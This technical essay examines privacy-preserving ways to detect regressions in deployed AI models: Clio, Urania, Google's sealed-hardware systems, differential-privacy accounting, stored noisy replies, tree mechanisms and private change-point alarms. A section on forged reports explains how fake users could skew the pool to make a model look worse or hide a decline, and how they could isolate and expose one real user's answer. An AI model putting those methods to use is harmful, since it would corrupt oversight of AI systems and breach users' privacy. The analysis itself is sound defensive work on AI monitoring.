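These studies also show that measurements are hard to trust when nobody can read the underlying work. Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. For example, if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. A weekly monitor that used this question could show a high failure rate for a system that was working well.

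### Urania and Google's sealed systems

Google's Urania does a similar job to Clio, but with differential privacy. It adds noise when grouping conversations, measuring each group's size and counting keywords from a fixed list. A model then writes each group's description from the keywords alone, so it cannot repeat details from anyone's conversation.

Privacy protection makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared the topics Urania found with those found without privacy protection. As they tightened the total privacy budget from 17 to 5, the share of the unprotected topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one of their examples, a question about reading the last character of a file came under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". A regression in one specialized task would be hard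 to find under such a broad heading.

The privacy test is weak evidence that Urania protects users. It measured how well someone could tell from the summaries whether a set of 100 conversations included one sensitive conversation. The score was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for a simplified copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing. With only 200 runs for each system, chance could easily explain the difference. The test also used ε = 21, which in theory allows one conversation to make a result more than a billion times as likely. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust Urania, but only when ε is small.

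With enough data, ε can be very small. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images with a total ε of at most 0.04. At that level, one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. For each of roughly 800 groups, they measured how often users did each of 21 things, such as discarding an image and sending nearly the same prompt again. A rise in such repeated attempts from one week to the next could be an early sign of a regression, but the study describes a single 90-day period.

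Google also runs its sealed-hardware system in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes and summarizes speech. A small language model sorts transcripts into topics, and the system releases only noisy counts. *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) puts the system's capacity at around 100,000 inputs per batch, enough for the 60% example even with device-level noise. According to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025), the privacy guarantee (ε = 1) covers each user. Cheu and colleagues, however, treat each upload as a separate unit, which gives weaker protection to someone who reports every week.

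Recorder's counts measure what people record but don't measure whether the summaries are right. Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a model inside the sealed hardware could grade the summaries, and Tandon lists automatic grading as future work. Gascón and Raykova give "Is the model drifting?" as a question that private analytics should answer. However, they announce a different use, measuring how well Android's safety tools detect threats, and no results from it have been published yet.

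*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes the closest thing to a regression check, a test of Google's phone keyboard. Google compared language models on 3.5 million devices each and found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people altered the keyboard's suggestions. A test with that many devices could detect a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in a yes-or-no measure near 60%. But this was an A/B test of new models, and the reported privacy budget applies to the training data. None of the published work on Clio, Urania or Google's sealed systems describes using them to detect a regression in a deployed model.

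### Forged and coordinated reports

A competitor might want a model to appear worse, and a provider might want to hide a decline. In a pool of 4,200 real users with central noise, adding one fake user for every 19 real ones (about 220 in total) would lower the share of good weeks from 60% to 57% if the fake users always reported bad weeks.

Adding noise on the device makes forgery easier. Honest devices sometimes randomly flip their answers, and the server corrects for that, but a fake user can skip the random step and always send "bad". The correction then counts each fake user as −0.58 of a good week instead of zero. In a pool of 20,000, about 520 fake users would produce the same fall, or one for every 38 real users. The server can't identify them, because honest users send the same answers.

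Fake users can also defeat a minimum group size. If 999 of the 1,000 users in a group are fake, whoever controls them can subtract their answers from the total and learn the one real user's answer. Differential privacy prevents this by adding noise that hides each person's answer no matter who else is in the group, but fake users can still skew the average.

Clio was able to help Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that generated spam because it analyzes what people write. A pool that receives only one bit from each user has much less information for detecting fake reports. It can make forgery slower and more expensive by accepting only one report per paying account and requiring eight weeks of baseline data first. A few known teams should also rerun their frozen cases to check for the same drop before anyone blames the provider.

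Users' reports can be coordinated even when each one is accurate. After a widely shared complaint, people who suspect a decline may be more likely to run their test that week, and to run it again if the first result looks fine. Automatic reporting on a fixed day avoids this.

### Volunteers and small groups

The people in these datasets are not a random sample. Google takes Recorder transcripts only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its products. The Claude Code sample for METR came from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. None of the three outside studies included customers on business plans or customers who call the models through their own programs, so an accounting firm on a business plan would not have been in the data.

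If volunteers do better than other users by the same amount every month, the difference cancels out when an analyst compares months. The greater danger is that the regression makes people stop reporting. Suppose a fault lowers the share of good weeks from 60% to 45% for the fifth of users with the hardest tasks and leaves everyone else at 60%. The overall share falls to 57%. If half of the affected users stop reporting, the reported share falls only to 58.3%, and detecting this smaller drop takes about 13,600 users in each period instead of 4,200. The pool should therefore also publish how many people stopped reporting, by type of task.

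Averages can hide severe harm to a small group even when no users leave. Oh and Bui (2026) make this argument in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, which concerns models that learn from data on users' own devices. They point out that the affected group may be too small to move an overall measure, and that privacy rules can prevent the operator from examining the group more closely. Their position paper includes no experiment, but arithmetic supports the point about averages.

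Suppose 2% of users work mainly with scanned documents, and a fault cuts their share of good weeks from 60% to 20%. The overall share falls by only 0.8 points, so detecting the fault in the whole pool would take about 59,000 users in each period. Among the users who work mainly with scans, 20 would be enough, or about 110 if each device adds noise at ε = 1. A pool of 20,000 has 400 such users, but a minimum group size of 1,000 would remove them from the dashboard, even though the fault is far easier to detect among them than in the whole pool.

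The operator could group people by the kind of material they use as well as by profession, so that accountants, lawyers and insurers who work with scans count together. It could also lower the minimum group size and add noise centrally, which would add an error of only about a third of a percentage point to the figure for 400 people at ε = 1. The operator can publish every group's figure at the same ε without weakening anyone's protection, provided each user belongs to only one group. Figures for overlapping groups have to share the privacy budget, which makes each one noisier.

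## Protecting users who report every week

A pool can give an early warning only if its users keep reporting, and each report reveals a little more about them. Randomized response, in which a device sometimes sends the wrong answer on purpose, hides a single answer well, but over many weeks the deliberate errors average out and no longer hide the user's usual answer.

Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) give an example in *RAPPOR* in which each reply is true 75% of the time. If a person whose true answer never changes replies 100 times, and 75 of the replies are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is around one in a trillion trillion. Repeated weekly good-or-bad reports can reveal the truth in the same way. At ε = 1, a firm that had only good weeks would send "good" about 38 times in a year, compared with about 14 times for a firm that had only bad weeks. An observer who judged each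 firm by its more frequent report would be wrong less than once in a thousand cases.

### How the privacy loss adds up

Under simple composition, the privacy losses of separate reports add up, so a year of weekly reports at ε = 1 has a total ε of 52. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) points out that one history can then make a series of replies up to e⁵² times as likely as another history would. That limit, about 4 × 10²², is too high to guarantee much privacy.

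Tighter accounting barely helps here. Advanced composition, which *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) sets beside the simple rule, allows a small chance *δ* that the limit fails. For *k* reports it gives

total ε = ε√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1).

With *k* = 52, ε = 1 and *δ* = one in a million, advanced composition gives a yearly total of 127, which is worse than the 52 from simple addition. The exact formula from *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives 48 at a *δ* of about 1.5 in a million. Advanced composition does better when each report has a small ε. At ε = 0.1 a week, it lowers the yearly total from 5.2 to 4.3. But an ε that small requires so much noise on each device that detecting a fall from 60% to 57% good weeks would take about 1.7 million users in each period.

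*Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (Joseph, Ullman and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that the ε of Apple's data collection could become unreasonably large within a fairly short time. The paper adds that Apple and Google also make it hard to link reports from the same user, which may protect people in practice but has no mathematical guarantee.

### One report or a whole history

A stated ε means little unless readers know what it covers. Report-level privacy, which researchers call event-level, limits how much a single report can change the published results, while person-level privacy limits the combined effect of all the reports one person ever sends.

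Suppose a law firm's agent works badly from March to June. Report-level protection at ε = 1 leaves real doubt about whether the agent worked badly in the week of March 9, but much less about whether it worked badly over the spring as a whole, which is probably what a rival would want to know.

A compromise is to limit the total privacy loss over any *w* consecutive weeks. With *w* = 8 and ε = 1, the limit covers a two-month episode, but the total over a full year can still reach about 7. *PLDP-IDS* (2026) lets each user choose the window length and ε.

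### Storing a noisy answer

With memoization, each device picks its noisy replies in advance, stores them and reuses them, so averaging its reports doesn't remove the noise. RAPPOR, which Google built into its Chrome browser, also sends a freshly randomized version of the stored reply each time, so that nobody can use the stored reply to track the device. Someone who collects enough reports will learn the stored reply but still can't be sure of the true answer.

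If a device stored one reply to "is the agent working well?" and sent it forever, no regression could ever show up. It therefore has to store one reply for good weeks and another for bad weeks. At ε = 1, chance divides the devices like this:

| Stored reply for a good week | Stored reply for a bad week | Share of devices | Effect of a regression on the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 53% | More "bad" |
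| Good | Good | 20% | None |
| Bad | Bad | 20% | None |
| Bad | Good | 7% | More "good" |

So 39% of the devices don't show the change at all, and 7% report it backwards. In a large pool, the overall share of "good" replies still falls by 1.4 points, as it would with fresh noise. A small group may have too few responsive devices to show the change.

The greater problem is privacy. The other 61% of devices switch replies whenever their week changes from good to bad or from bad to good, so their reports reveal the date of every change. Good weeks are also more common than bad ones, so after a year an observer can usually work out which reply means a good week. Erlingsson and colleagues say that memoization is fully effective only if the true answer stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that memoization violates differential privacy, because the data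 collector can tell a user whose answer changes from one whose answer doesn't, however small ε is.

This method works better for habits that rarely change. In Microsoft's version, which Ding and colleagues designed for daily app use, each device picks a cut-off at random and rounds each figure up or down depending on which side it falls, so small changes seldom alter the reply. With the coarsest rounding, a fall from 32 to 30 correct invoices out of 40 would cross the cut-off on only one device in 20, although the average across devices would still be right.

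One test of how well users blend together used 31 days of data from 3 million people. For each of two apps, more than 2 million users shared a single pattern, the same rounded value every day. But between 1% and 5% had a pattern that at most one other user shared. Among AI users, a regression that hit everyone would make many devices change their reported values in the same week, which would give each user some cover, but a firm whose own agent had broken would stand out.

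Randomly flipping some of the stored replies each week makes it harder to tell when a change happened. A 10% flip rate increases the error by a quarter, so the pool needs 56% more users to keep the same precision.

### Adding noise to totals

If a trusted server or secure aggregation produces the totals, the noise can be added to the totals instead. The standard way to publish a running count is the tree mechanism, which Dwork and colleagues (2010) and Chan, Shi and Song (2011) developed independently. According to *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023), Dwork and colleagues treated both report-level and person-level privacy, while Chan, Shi and Song treated only report-level privacy.

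For eight weeks of reports, the server computes 15 totals: eight for single weeks, four for pairs of weeks, two for four-week blocks and one for all eight weeks. Each report enters four of them, one of each length. To keep ε at 1 for a report, each total gets a quarter of the budget, which means noise with a standard deviation of 5.7 users. The count through week 7 is then

weeks 1–4 + weeks 5–6 + week 7.

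*Private Continual Release of Real-Valued Data Streams* (2018) uses the same example. The noise in the three totals has a combined standard deviation of 9.8. If the server instead added noise directly to each of the eight running counts, each count would need noise with a standard deviation of 11.3, because a report from week 1 would affect all of them.

Adding noise to each weekly count separately is simpler and even more accurate over eight weeks. Each report enters only one weekly count, so each count can use the whole privacy budget and needs noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4 users. The sum of seven such counts has a standard deviation of 3.7. The tree becomes more accurate only after about 1,000 periods, which is six weeks of hourly counts but 19 years of weekly ones. Monitoring for regressions also relies mainly on counts from recent weeks, not the total since the pool began.

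Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026) proved in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that, when *δ* is zero, no method's largest expected error can grow more slowly with the number of periods than the binary tree's. This doesn't justify using the tree for a weekly pool, because the result concerns growth over long streams and assumes that each person contributes to at most one event.

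Protecting a person's whole year requires 52 times as much noise in each weekly count as protecting a single week, or about 74 users. Among 20,000 users, that noise is only 0.37 percentage points, roughly the same as the ordinary sampling error of 0.35. Among the 400 who work mainly with scans, it is 18 points. If the pool accepts a *δ* of one in a million, Gaussian noise reduces this to about 10 points, according to the formula that *Differentially Private Continual Release of Histograms and Related Queries* (2023) uses for the tree. A group of this size could still detect a 40-point collapse within a few weeks, but not a modest decline.

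### Rotating panels

Another solution is to have each user report less often. The pool could divide its 20,000 users into 52 panels of about 385, with one panel reporting each week. Each person then sends one report a year, so ε = 1 covers the whole year.

When the device adds the noise, this is far better than having everyone report weekly at ε = 1/52. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* shows that privacy makes a change harder to locate by a factor proportional to 1/tanh²(ε/2), which is 4.7 at ε = 1 and about 10,800 at ε = 1/52. By this measure, 385 reports at ε = 1 are as informative as 82 exact answers, while 20,000 reports at ε = 1/52 are only as informative as two.

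If the noise is added centrally, to the total, the advice reverses and everyone should report every week. A panel of 385 needs less noise per count, but the count is also smaller, so the noise in the published percentage is 0.37 points either way. The sampling error, however, is 2.5 points with the panel and only 0.35 when everyone reports.

*PLDP-IDS* also divides the users rather than each user's budget, and it points out that when people choose their own protection, those with more sensitive data tend to choose more. If lawyers who handle mergers report once a year and accountants report monthly, the pooled reports will mostly reflect accounting unless the lawyers' reports are given more weight. It isn't clear how best to use unequal contributions, and *Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) leaves open whether to discard the extra reports from frequent users.

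### Publishing only the alarm

A pool doesn't have to publish a figure every week if all anyone needs is a warning. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, showed how to keep the weekly score secret. For each possible starting date *k*, the server adds up the evidence from every report since then:

score(*k*) = Σ ln(probability after a regression / probability before it).

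Suppose the regression would lower the share of good weeks from 60% to 57%. For each possible start date, the server keeps a score of the reports since then. Each "bad" report adds ln(0.43 / 0.40), or 0.072, and each "good" one subtracts 0.051. The server adds noise to the highest score and compares the result with a noisy threshold. Until the result passes the threshold, the server publishes only "no alarm". These repeated announcements don't each use up privacy budget, so one ε covers the entire wait. After an alarm, the server estimates when the change began by adding noise to each date's score and publishing the date with the highest result. Further monitoring needs a new privacy budget.

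The noise must be large enough to hide any single report, which can change the score by at most 0.12 in this example. After the regression, 20,000 weekly reports raise the score by about 37 a week, so the noise makes the regression only slightly harder to detect. A change from 20% to 80% would be easier to detect, but each report could then change the score by up to 2.8, and hiding it would take more noise.

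The mathematical guarantees look worse. At 95% confidence and ε = 1, the paper's formulas put the estimated date within 48,000 reports of the true one without privacy (2.4 weeks for this pool) and within 217,000 with it (11 weeks). Both figures are conservative upper limits, and most of the gap between them comes from how the proof divides up the possible error. In simulations of a change from 20% to 80%, a window of 200 observations was enough to date the change but too small for live monitoring, for which Cummings and colleagues used 700.

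The method assumes known success rates before and after the change. In simulations, it still worked well when the true change was larger than the assumed one. Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues (2019), in *Privately detecting changes in unknown distributions*, later developed versions that don't need either rate.

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, built a private version of the CUSUM chart with half the noise on the threshold and a quarter of the noise on the score. Part of the saving comes from not reserving any budget to date the change. When false alarms are rare, its delay is at most about

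ln(*γ*) / (*h* × *I*), where *h* = min(ε / 2Δ, 1).

Here *γ* is the average number of checks between false alarms, *I* is the average rise in the score per check after a regression, and Δ is the most that one report can change the score. With Δ = 0.12, any ε above 0.25 gives *h* = 1, so report-level privacy at ε = 1 adates almost no delay. To protect a person's whole year of weekly reports with a total ε of 1, each report gets an ε of 1/52, which lowers *h* to 0.078. For one false alarm in 335 weeks, the formula then gives a delay of ln(335) / (0.078 × 37), or about two weeks.

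*Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) extends this to several streams. A pool could keep one chart for each type of task and add the charts together to detect a fault in some tasks without knowing in advance which ones. The paper's privacy guarantee, like Xie and Zhang's, protects a single observation, not a person's history.

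### Letting devices vote on an update

The saving from publishing only an alarm depends on a server that can use the true answers. Joseph and colleagues note that the underlying technique provably has no equivalent when each device adds its own noise. Their substitute is a vote:

1. The server publishes its current estimate of the success rate.
2. Each device compares its recent average with its average at the last update.
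3. The device sends a noisy vote on whether the estimate needs to change. Devices that see a large difference vote in more periods than those that see a small one.
4. If enough devices vote for a change, all of them send a new noisy average.

Each device can base only a limited number of votes and averages on real data. Once it reaches that limit, it sends random replies, so its total privacy loss stays within ε however long the system runs. Small differences therefore don't use up the privacy budget every week.

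The obstacle for this pool is the amount of data each device needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, an error of 3 points requires about 1,100 observations per device in every reporting period. Someone who gives an agent one job a week would need 21 years to collect that many. A team could run its 40 frozen cases 28 times each, but few would pay for that. The accuracy guarantee also requires every group with its own success rate to include at least about 3,500 of the 20,000 users, so it doesn't cover the 400 who work with scans.

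### The options for 20,000 users

The table compares the methods when the share of good weeks falls from 60% to 57%, with weekly checks and an average of one false alarm every 335 weeks.

| Method | ε for one report | ε for one person's year | Checks until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on each device | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Stored replies on each device | 1 | No limit, since changes are visible | 1 |
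| Noise on each device, budget split over the year | 0.02 | 1 | About 150 |
| Noise on each device, one report a year | 1 | 1 | About 20 |
| Noise on each device, four reports a year | 1 | 4 | About 7 |
| Noise on weekly totals, set for one report | 1 | 52 | 1 |
| Noise on weekly totals, set for the year | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Private alarm only, set for the year | 0.02 | 1 | 2 or 3 |

All of these figures are calculated on the assumptions that the pool's normal success rate is known exactly, that every user reports when asked, and that the regression affects everyone alike. The measured results come from other kinds of data, such as Microsoft's records of app use, and nobody has tested these methods on reports about AI models.

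The one-week delays are probably too optimistic. With 20,000 users, the sampling error is very small, so a busy quarter-end that lowered everyone's success rate by a percentage point would matter more than the privacy noise. Checking against a comparison group would add time under every method.

For a pool this large, adding noise to the weekly totals is the best choice, preferably with secure aggregation. It protects a whole year at ε = 1 with almost no delay. Users who trust only their own devices have to accept a slower warning, and four reports a year seems a reasonable compromise. The pool would then take seven weeks to detect a small loss in live work, which no single team could measure quickly. One accounting team needs about as long, eight Mondays, to detect a much larger drop of 5 points in its own frozen cases.
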